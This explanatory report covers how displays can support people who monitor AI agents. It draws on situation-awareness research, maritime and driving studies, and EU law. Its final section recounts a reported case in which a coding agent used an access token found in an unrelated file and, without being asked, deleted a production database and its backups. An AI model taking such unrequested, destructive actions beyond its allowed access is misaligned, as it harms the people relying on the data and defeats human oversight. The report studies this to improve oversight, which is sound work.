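# Situation awareness displays for people who monitor AI agents: what to show and how

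## What monitoring an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human direction at each step. Most current agents combine a large language model, which generates text, with tools that turn some of that text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. An operator is the person who monitors an agent and can stop, correct or overrule it. Operators see most of the agent's work through a display, which here means everything an interface shows them about the agent and its task, including alerts and approval requests. Much of the theory about such displays comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and military robotics that began long before language-model agents existed.

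Recent research has concentrated on software developers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) cite surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers who use agents increasingly act as supervisors, setting a direction, tracking progress and judging the output.

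This report will return to the example of an invented agent that maintains a company's web service. The agent installs updates, restarts servers and deletes old files, both on the live system that customers use and on a test copy. Its operator is an engineer who also has other work to do. The operator monitors the agent on a display and can pause it, reject an action or take over.

### Monitoring and intervening

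*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of human oversight on two activities, monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. In between, the operator judges how serious the risk is and decides whether and how to intervene. An intervention changes what the agent does next, so the operator then returns to monitoring.

To intervene, the operator needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. There must also be an action available that still addresses the risk. If the maintenance agent deletes a directory in half a second, the engineer cannot stop the deletion, even if the display reports it perfectly.

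Gaube and colleagues also distinguish this real-time work from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many runs together to redesign or retrain the system. An engineer who reads through a month of the maintenance agent's actions and then narrows its permissions is doing systemic oversight. This report covers displays for the person dealing with a particular task.

### Watching, approving and reviewing

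Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight work. Developers configured the agent before giving it a task, planned with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so other workplaces may well add to the list. Approval requests cut across it, since an agent may stop for permission at any point in its work. Once the agent is under way, the operator can be in any of three settings:

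- **Watching live.** The agent keeps going whether or not anyone looks. The operator has to notice a problem and interrupt in time.
- **Approving single actions.** The agent halts and waits for a yes or no. Noticing the request is easy; the difficulty is judging one command without having followed the steps that led to it.
- **Reviewing finished work.** The operator has time to think, but can only accept, repair or undo.

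A person who does well in one of these settings may lack the information to do well in another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a mistake in the details of a command. For example, the maintenance agent's plan to "delete backups older than 90 days" looks sensible on the screen even if the command that carries it out points to the wrong directory.

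Reviewing the result does not make up for careless approval either. A command can destroy data, and a file read can expose a password, without changing the code that the developer later inspects. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they reviewed code and approved actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure is self-reported, and it would include a developer who often approves file reads without a close look but studies every deletion. Even so, it shows that being careful about code and being careful about actions are separate habits, apart from the approval fatigue that sets in when requests are frequent.

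Some agents act too fast, or on too much data, for a person monitoring them to prevent an error. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, calls such work "on-the-loop". The operator can switch the system off or change how it behaves from then on, but nobody expects them to step in before an error happens.

### Situation awareness

To judge well, the operator needs situation awareness. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who divided it into three levels in 1988. The levels are, in order, perception of the relevant elements in the surroundings, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of their state into the near future.

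An operator can read every line on the screen and still reach only the first level, perception. The maintenance agent's operator is at this level when they see that the agent has listed the files in a directory on a server whose disk is almost full. They reach comprehension when they realise that the server is the live one and that the files are the only backups of the customer database. They reach projection when they foresee that the agent will delete the files to make room for an update, and that nobody could then restore the database if the update failed.

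The National Academies committee cites a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. The studies span a wide range of fields, but the count doesn't show how many other studies found no link. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) reports from a meta-analysis of 37 studies that people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. An operator's sense of being aware of the situation is therefore weak evidence that a display works.

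In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned Endsley's levels, which describe what a person knows, into a list of what an interface should show. Their model, known as the SAT model, came out of the US Army Research Laboratory. They define agent transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process.

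| SAT level | What the display shows | What it supports | Maintenance agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Perception | Updating the live server; next action: delete old files |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it takes into account | Comprehension | Disk 96% full; the update needs 10 GB |
| 3 | The agent's projections: consequences, chances of success, and how uncertain these are | Projection | Done in about six minutes; small chance of an outage |

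*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display built on this pattern for a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Icons show the robot's plan, the factor that most influences its choice (such as time or remaining resources) and the outcome it predicts. Experiments have since compared displays that add the levels one at a time.

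The SAT levels are independent, unlike Endsley's, which build on one another. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning. They also want the operator's trust to match the agent's reliability, so that the operator accepts good actions and overrides bad ones. They do not expect transparency to raise trust, and if the agent is unreliable, a good display should lower it.

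The SAT model covers only the agent, but an operator needs to be aware of more than that. Endsley (2023) distinguishes three kinds of awareness: of the task and the world, of the AI system, and of how people and the system divide the work. For example, the engineer has to know that the payment system is busy on Friday evenings, whether or not the agent takes this into account.

### Why watching is hard

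People lose track of a task when they stop doing it and only watch, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley attributes this loss of awareness to poor information displays, lapses of vigilance combined with complacency, and a lack of mental engagement when someone or something else does the work. Slides from SA Technologies, the company Endsley heads, divide the problem into two parts. The operator has to detect that the automation has failed, then work out what state the system is in. For the maintenance agent, the second part could mean finding out which of twelve servers already run the new version, which run the old one, and which are partly updated.

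Trained professionals have this difficulty too. Endsley cites a study that found 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which the pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing.

The classic account of why this happens is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about chemical plants and other process industries. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. But skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced again.

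People who take over from an automatic system also lack knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to do this. Constant watching can't supply the knowledge either, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

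Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the maintenance agent restarts a failing program each time it crashes, the website stays up and every indicator looks normal while the fault gets worse.

Bainbridge points out that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to confirm that the decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The person can at most judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that if the person must follow the details, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

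Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this carries over almost entirely to AI agents, and that oversight wears down the abilities it depends on. For now, however, an agent that needs correcting several times an hour keeps its operator in practice, as Bainbridge observed that frequent alarms do. That protection shrinks as agents improve. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is the general rule that the more reliable and extensive the automation, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

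*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. In one condition, students used an agent that edited their code. In the other, they used a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a large effect.

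When the students had to extend their programs without the agent, its users scored only slightly higher, and they scored lower once the researchers accounted for the better code they had started from. This matters for display design because the agent's users could inspect every proposed change and read a summary of what the agent had done, yet they still did not take the information in. The study used students and an older model, GPT-4.1, and it measured how well people understood finished code, not how well they could spot a failure in a running system.

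### Three conditions for successful monitoring

Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring helps to locate such failures. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the operator searches for cues that something is wrong and collects evidence until it justifies stepping in. This requires that the right information is available and that the operator detects it and interprets it correctly.

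Suppose the maintenance agent is about to delete the only backups. If neither the display nor the data behind it shows that these are the only copies, the information is unavailable, however closely the engineer looks. If it is on line 400 of a log, it is available, but the engineer will probably not detect it. If the engineer reads that line and mistakes the server for the test copy, they have detected the information but misinterpreted it.

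Adding information fixes only the first of these failures, and it can worsen the second by burying the important cue among others. Availability also depends on timing, since a cue that arrives after the deletion is of no use to someone watching live.

### Displays, traces and explanations

The log in that example is a trace, the step-by-step record of an agent's actions and written reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues list what a trace can include: reasoning in plain language, the tools the agent chose and the exact inputs it gave them, its plans, its exchanges with other software components, and whatever it produced along the way. All this appears faster than a person can read it, so even a full trace can leave the operator unable to detect what matters. A display selects from the trace and can also add facts the trace may lack, such as an independent reading of which server is live.

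An explanation gives the logic or factors behind an agent's action, usually after the agent has decided. Endsley writes in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* that situation awareness needs displays that are "current and prospective", whereas explainable AI is "primarily retrospective" and builds mental models, which are people's general understanding of how a system works. The National Academies committee expects explanations in fast-moving situations to help mainly the next time, by improving people's mental models, while the current decision depends on what the display shows now.

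The committee reports that some people disagree with that division of labour. They argue that people in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate an AI system while it works, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee left the matter to further research.

Whether information counts as display or explanation also depends on the setting. A short reason beside a pending action is part of a display, at level 2 of the SAT model, but the same reason in next week's incident report is an explanation. The committee acknowledges that explanations can directly affect a decision when there is time to absorb them, and an approval request creates some of that time by making the agent wait. An engineer watching the maintenance agent live needs to see the coming deletion first, while an engineer whom the agent has asked for permission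 has time to read the reason for it.

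## Working out what the operator needs to know

The maintenance agent's trace may run to thousands of lines, and a designer could put any of them on the screen. To choose well, the designer has to know which decisions the engineer faces. Goal-directed task analysis identifies these decisions by starting from the operator's goals and working down to the individual facts the operator needs, whether or not the agent records them.

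### From goals to information

The analyst builds a tree in three steps:

1. List what the operator is trying to achieve, from the overall purpose of the job down to sub-goals.
2. Under each sub-goal, write the decisions the operator has to make to reach it, phrased as questions.
3. Under each decision, write the information the operator needs to answer the question, sorted by Endsley's three levels: what to perceive, what to comprehend and what to foresee.

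Most of the material comes from interviews with experienced practitioners. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, Dulude (2024) asked members of a professional forum how they turn interviews into a goal tree. Endsley replied that analysts usually draft one right after the first interview, also drawing on observations and background knowledge. Each later interview fills gaps or changes the structure. One interview rarely covers the whole job because experts focus on different goals.

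Written procedures can't replace the interviews, because experts may rely on rules that no official manual would contain. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who looked towards the city centre and counted how many floors of the buildings were clear of the fog. The forecaster's rule, which worked, was that if the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch.

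Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, applied the method to a single manoeuvre, docking at a wharf in Trois-Rivières, Quebec, that lies at a right angle to the river. They interviewed eight ship pilots for one to two hours each, showed them a video of the docking to help them remember it, and let them correct the draft tree. The finished tree had 8 main goals, 50 sub-goals and decisions, and 116 pieces of information: 80 to perceive, 26 to comprehend and 10 to foresee. To turn into the basin, for example, pilots need to perceive the wind, the current and the ship's speed over the ground. They also need to comprehend how far that speed is from the one they want and foresee where the ship will be during the turn.

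Pilots who arrived from upstream used two strategies for docking, but their goals and information needs were much the same. This is a good reason to start from goals, because a display designed around those goals can remain useful when procedures change.

The tree also has weaknesses. The pandemic kept the researchers off the ships, so the pilots worked from memory, and all eight were highly experienced. Some entries name an instrument, such as the electronic chart, instead of the fact a pilot reads from it. A designer who copied those entries would reproduce the existing instruments without learning what pilots need to know from them.

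### One decision worked through

Suppose an analyst interviews the engineers who maintained the web service before the agent took over. The engineers' overall goal is to keep the service running and its data recoverable. One sub-goal is to install updates without losing anything irreplaceable. When a disk is nearly full, that sub-goal leads to a decision about whether the agent should delete particular files now.

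| Level | What the engineer needs to know | Where the display can get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Which server the command will run on, and whether customers use it | The company's list of servers |
| Perception | Exactly which files the command will delete | A trial run that lists the files without deleting them |
| Perception | Where other backups are, and when someone last restored one successfully | The backup system |
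| Comprehension | Whether these are the only usable copies of the customer database | The file list compared with the backup system |
| Comprehension | Whether the command matches the plan the engineer approved | The trial run compared with the plan |
| Projection | What would be lost for good if the update then failed | The backup system |
| Projection | When the disk will fill up if the engineer refuses | Disk measurements from recent days |

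Only the plan and the command come from the agent. A designer who started from the SAT model, which covers only the agent, would probably show the agent's reason for the deletion, which is that the disk is 96% full. This is true, but it doesn't help the engineer decide whether the files are safe to delete.

Some items in the table also affect the decision more than others. The engineer can approve the deletion without knowing much else if a tested backup exists elsewhere, but should refuse if none exists, however full the disk is. The approval request therefore needs to include the state of the other backups, even if the agent never looked for any.

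### From a task analysis to a display for ships

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at the Norwegian ship-certification company DNV, and colleagues followed this kind of analysis through to an experiment. They studied systems that steer a ship clear of other vessels while a person supervises, possibly from a control centre on land. International collision regulations determine which ship must give way and which must hold its course and speed ("stand on").

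Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), brings together the programme's research. The team began by observing and interviewing 11 navigators at work. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023) shows that they also drew on the collision regulations, written procedures and case studies. They checked the results with experts in workshops. They described how navigators avoid collisions themselves, then how the job changes when a system steers. They concluded that supervisors can't understand such a system's decisions without some insight into how it processes information.

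This gave the team a list of information but not yet a design. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, point out that a task analysis doesn't determine how much of the information to show, or when. Showing all of it at once would probably overload the supervisor, but if the display showed only isolated items, the supervisor might not grasp the system's reasoning.

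To sort the list, the team used a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The model divides information processing into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. It originally helped engineers choose which stages to automate, but the maritime team used it to choose what a system should disclose. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023), they name four kinds of information: what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do.

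The display adds these in roughly the reverse order. The researchers reasoned that supervisors want to know first whether the system will avoid the collision at all, and only then how it reached its decision. They designed three layers, each added on top of the last:

| Layer | What appears on the radar screen and beside it |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions and planned actions | The ship's planned track for three steps of six minutes each; current and next speed and course; "GW" if the ship will give way |
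| Reasoning | The vessel on a collision course in red; another vessel that affects the manoeuvre in orange; the type of encounter; where the ship has room to move; the factors behind the choice of a safe speed |
| Perceived information | Every vessel the system has detected, with its type; the status of the sensors |

Following the same pattern, the maintenance agent's display would first show the upcoming deletion and the update that follows it, then the disk measurements that led to the deletion, and finally the full list of what the agent has read.

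Five navigators contributed to the design. In one workshop, two navigators talked through five traffic situations while looking at the display. The researchers asked them how the system would resolve each conflict, not how they would resolve it. An experienced navigator may know the right manoeuvre without understanding what the system is about to do.

### What the navigators understood

In the final experiment, from *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted information from a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which determined how much of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs the navigators saw.

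More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down at every level of transparency, except that the extra information cancelled out its effect on comprehension, Endsley's second level. With that information, navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in difficult traffic.

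However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. This slowdown means that the effect on task performance reported in the thesis wasn't simply an improvement. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care with time-critical applications. A supervisor whose ship plots its course 18 minutes ahead may have time for the extra reading, but an engineer trying to interrupt a running command may not. The navigators' task was to interpret the display, so the experiment measured how well and how quickly they understood the system, not how often they would stop a bad manoeuvre.

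A simulator study from Tromsø, Norway, had less consistent results. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested layers made of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers pause the simulation, hide the screens and ask participants what is going on. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection. But not all three levels of awareness improved with the layers, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

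In both studies, the benefit depended on which level of awareness was measured. The 34 navigators gained most visibly in comprehension, while the Tromsø participants favoured help with projection. The second result partly reflects taste, since people can like a layer that does not make them more aware. The passivity is more worrying. If it means that navigators went along with whatever the system proposed, a plan that is easy to follow may also be easy to accept without thinking. The studies are also not fully independent, because van de Merwe worked on both.

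A later paper, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), tested a display that showed only part of the system's reasoning. The display compared the system's proposed route with an alternative, such as slowing down or turning the other way. It named only the objective on which the proposed route did best against that alternative, for example the distance at which the ships would pass each other. Four experienced officers tried it in four encounters each. They found the comparisons valuable when several vessels were involved, but said they could also add to their workload. Jose and colleagues suggest offering the comparisons on request or only in certain situations.

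### What overseers ask for

The maritime team studied people who already knew the underlying job and designed a display for them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), overseers designed the displays themselves. Twelve people with grading experience in psychology or computer science took part in four workshops. They first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Then they discussed what had gone wrong and built paper mock-ups of a better display.

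Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the AI but fell back into old grading habits because the answers were laid out like an exam.

Some of the participants' requests would fit well in a goal tree. They wanted to know how certain the AI was, which parts of an answer had decided the mark, and where the AI was generally strong or weak. They also wanted to sort the answers so they could start with unusual ones or those from students just below the pass mark.

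Participants also made requests that had little to do with information about the AI. They wanted a clear account of their own responsibilities, contact with other overseers and a sense that their work mattered. One group added a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues take the wish for company seriously but warn that a human-like AI could bias overseers or lead them to rely on it too much.

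Two groups deliberately left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because overseers who have one tend to grade everything again. The controls on a display also shape what operators think their job is, which a list of information needs would miss. Leaving out the buttons wouldn't work for approval requests, which exist to get a yes or no, but it might suit the engineer who reviews what the maintenance agent did overnight. Given fifty "accept" buttons, the engineer would probably click through them all instead of going straight to the three changes that affected customer data.

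The grading task had no direct time pressure, and the result was a set of paper mock-ups, so the workshops are better evidence of what overseers want than of what helps them.

### Sorting explanations by level

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a way to organise such requests. Their Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI, or SAFE-AI, applies Endsley's levels to explanations:

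- At the level of perception, an explanation covers what the system did or is doing.
- At the level of comprehension, it covers why the system did this, and what that means in terms of the system's goals.
- At the level of projection, it covers what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for the outcome to be different.

Designers using the framework work out what users need to know at each level, then test an explanation by asking users about that information. If the engineer needs to know whether another backup exists, the test should include that question. Asking whether the explanation was clear is not enough.

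Most of what the graders wanted to know about individual marks belongs to the comprehension level. They asked for the passages that decided a mark and the steps behind it, and asked much less about what the AI would do with a slightly different answer. The AI's overall accuracy doesn't fit neatly into any level because it describes the system as a whole, not a particular decision. It helps an overseer build a mental model of the system before the work begins.

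### What European law requires

For some systems, the law also determines part of what an overseer must be able to understand. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems that grade students, select job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. A provider must design and supply such a system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

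- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The first three items concern the overseer's understanding, and the other two concern the power to act on it. Article 14 does not prescribe a particular display or explicitly require a forecast of what the system will do next. A task analysis could help a provider work out which limitations are "relevant" to a given job. The maintenance agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category if it only looked after an ordinary company website.

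Under the Act's original 2024 timetable, Article 14 applies from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those in products already covered by EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. If the dates are postponed, the duty might not yet apply to most high-risk systems in December 2026, as it would under the original timetable. Providers need to check the amended text of the Act before relying on either timetable.

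### Do people use what they ask for?

People in interviews and workshops may ask for more information than they would use. For example, several workshop groups wanted certainty scores. *When Transparency Fails* reports an experiment on a simple simulated collision-avoidance task, in which an imperfect but highly reliable decision aid sometimes gave a measure of confidence with its recommendations. Participants who followed the aid kept a safer distance from other ships, but the confidence measure did not make them follow the aid more often overall or manoeuvre more safely.

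The graders may still be right, because they wanted certainty scores mainly to choose which of 82 answers to check, and the people in the ship task had no set of cases to choose from. Whether a piece of information is useful can depend on the decision being made.

Goal-directed task analysis offers some protection here, because every item in the tree has to belong to a decision, and the analyst can ask whether a different value would change that decision. Suppose the engineer asks to see how confident the maintenance agent is that a deletion is safe. The engineer need not refuse because of low confidence if a tested backup exists, and should not approve because of high confidence if there is no backup. The approval request can therefore omit the score, even though the engineer asked for it. The same test removes information that arrives too late to act on, which fits van de Merwe's warning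 that transparency has limited effect when the supervisor has no means of control.

But the test is coarse. The docking pilots' tree still had 116 pieces of information, each relevant to some part of the manoeuvre. Interviews can also produce too short a list, because experts leave out cues they use without thinking, as the forecaster might have left out the buildings in the fog. Analysts can reduce both errors by watching people work. To find out what a piece of information contributes, they have to add it to or remove it from a display and measure the difference, as in the 34-navigator experiment, which compared levels of transparency.

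### Failures that nobody listed

The maritime team had advantages that the designer of a general-purpose agent lacks. Their system did one job under one set of rules, and their experts had done that job by hand. Even so, they had to leave out bad weather and technical failures, and in the 70 traffic situations they prepared, the ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time.

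*The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of factors that make up a scenario. Human testers can't go through them all, and some important situations might arise only once in a hundred years. An AI agent that can run any command and use many different tools has far more ways to fail than a navigation system, so nobody could list them in advance.

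That rules out a display built from a complete list of failures. It is less of a problem for a goal tree, which contains what the operator wants to protect and has to decide. The maintenance agent might delete the wrong files because it misread a path, confused two servers or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a document. An engineer who can see which files the command will delete, and that no other copy exists, can stop the deletion in all three cases, even if the analyst thought of none of these causes.

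Designers can also analyse a job that nobody has done before. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis to Define Human Interface Requirements* presents a technique for process control plants that have no close counterpart. The technique grew out of a method that breaks a system down into goals and the means of reaching them, so the analyst can start from the plant's purpose when there are no experienced operators to interview.

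Writing the tree is harder when an agent's goals change from one task to the next. If the maintenance agent also starts drafting contracts with suppliers, the tree for the web service won't cover that work. A designer can write one short general tree for all tasks, with questions such as what an action will change, who it affects, whether anyone can undo it and whether the operator asked for it. The designer can then add detailed branches for the most common or most dangerous kinds of work. But the general questions won't reveal a harmful clause that only a lawyer would recognise.

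It is also unclear whether the operator should detect that an agent has moved beyond the work it can handle or the agent should report it, a question Van de Merwe raises for ships and leaves open. Relying on the agent's report is risky, since an agent that misinterprets its surroundings may not detect its mistake. For the operator to notice, the display must include facts from sources other than the agent. After each incident, engineers can extend the display by working out which fact would have led the operator to step in and adding it to the tree.

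## The agent's picture of its surroundings

An agent can act sensibly on a mistaken picture of where it is. Suppose someone set up one of the company's live servers by copying the test server, and forgot to change the word "test" in a configuration file. The maintenance agent reads the file, concludes that it is on the test server, and begins clearing out old data, which would be reasonable on a test server.

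### Four things that can differ

| | In this example | Where the operator can find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world | The server is live and customers are using it | The company's list of servers; current customer traffic |
| The agent's inputs | A configuration file containing the word "test" | The trace, which includes the result of each command |
| The agent's representation | This server is the test copy | Nowhere directly |
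| The agent's account | "Removing old files from the test server" | The agent's messages and written reasoning |

The agent's representation is what the agent takes its surroundings to be, whether or not that is true. Any state inside the system counts if it stands for something outside, such as a server being live, and affects what the system does. It need not involve conscious belief. A representation can be missing, for example if nothing inside the agent marks the server as either live or test.

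An agent's representation of its surroundings can be wrong even when its inputs are right, because the agent can misinterpret them. The remedy depends on whether the agent lacked the information or misread it. If the maintenance agent never saw the list of servers, the engineer can supply it, but supplying it again may not help if the agent read the list and confused two similar names.

The operator most needs to see where the agent's representation differs from the world in a way that would change a decision. Facts about the world are enough for judging a single action at the moment of approval. An engineer who knows that no other backup exists can refuse a deletion without knowing why the agent proposed it. But refusing the deletion leaves the agent's mistake about the server in place, so the agent may try to free up the disk in some other harmful way. The mistake began when the agent read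 the configuration file, perhaps an hour earlier, and an engineer who saw it then could prevent everything that follows from it.

A display built only from the agent's account can't reveal this difference. In the example, the account is honest because it matches the agent's representation, but that representation is wrong. The screen would show "test server" and "removing old files", which are consistent with each other, so the engineer would have no reason to look further. An account can also fail to match the representation, and then the display misinforms the operator about the agent as well as the server.

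A display can expose an agent's honest mistakes about its environment fairly easily if it has another source of information about that environment. Before starting, the agent could enter which environment it is working in, and ordinary software could compare the entry with the company's list of servers and alert the engineer if they differ. This check requires no access to the agent's internals, but it would miss an agent that writes "live" and then acts as if the server were the test copy.

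### What the Tempe car took a pedestrian to be

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a record of how the car represented its surroundings, down to tenths of a second.

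The system reported no sensor failures. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash. It could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her to be | Where it expected her to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
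| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere; from 3.9 seconds, along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Nowhere and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere; from 2.5 seconds, along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The labels mattered because the system used them to predict movement. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains that the system based each prediction on the usual goal for that type of object and the positions where it had already detected the object. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. Once a newly labelled bicycle had a goal, the system predicted that the bicycle would follow its lane. It predicted that an "other" would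 stay where it was. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the system represented her as a series of new objects, none of them crossing. The designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

The operator saw none of this. While the car was moving, a tablet on the centre console showed the route and the car's progress along it. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed its braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms. The system did not alert the operator until the delay ended, when it made a sound 0.2 seconds before impact.

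Showing the labels on the tablet would probably not have saved the woman. The operator had spent about five of the last six seconds looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. An attentive operator would have been watching the road, and labels on the tablet could have distracted her from it.

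The representation could have been more useful for triggering an alert. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the system repeatedly changed its classification of an object close to the car's path. Software can detect such instability and sound a warning without anyone reading a screen, though it would also produce false alarms.

A disagreement with an independent system could also have triggered a warning. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these were inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations.

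Engineers replaying recorded drives had a better chance of finding the underlying flaw than anyone in the driver's seat. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber then ran the crash's sensor data through a version with this and other changes. Uber reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it.

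### What the PocketOS agent took a volume to be

The Tempe investigators could read the car's representation of its surroundings from a log. Nobody has a comparable record for the coding agent that deleted the data of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a code editor. On 24 April 2026, it was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes.

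The next day, the company's founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. It describes how the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command. The volume held the production data, the live data that customers depend on. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours.

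Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each side had an interest in how it told the story, since Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway was promoting its own safeguards. But they agree on the command, where the agent got the token, and that the deletion ran at once. Railway later recovered the database, after PocketOS had already gone back to a three-month-old backup.

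Together, the two accounts yield a list of facts about the operational context, the setting that decides whether an action is right. A display could have shown all of these before the command ran:

| Fact | Where a display could have got it |
| --- | --- |
| The volume held live customer data | Railway's records |
| The token gave access to everything in the account, although PocketOS had created it only to manage web domains | Railway's token settings |
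| The volume's backups would disappear along with it | Railway's documentation |
| A deletion by this route was immediate, while one made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours | Railway's deletion rules |
| The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old | PocketOS's backup records |
| Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything | The operator's instructions |

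Something would also have had to hold the command back until a person had read the list. Neither Cursor nor Railway's interface did so.
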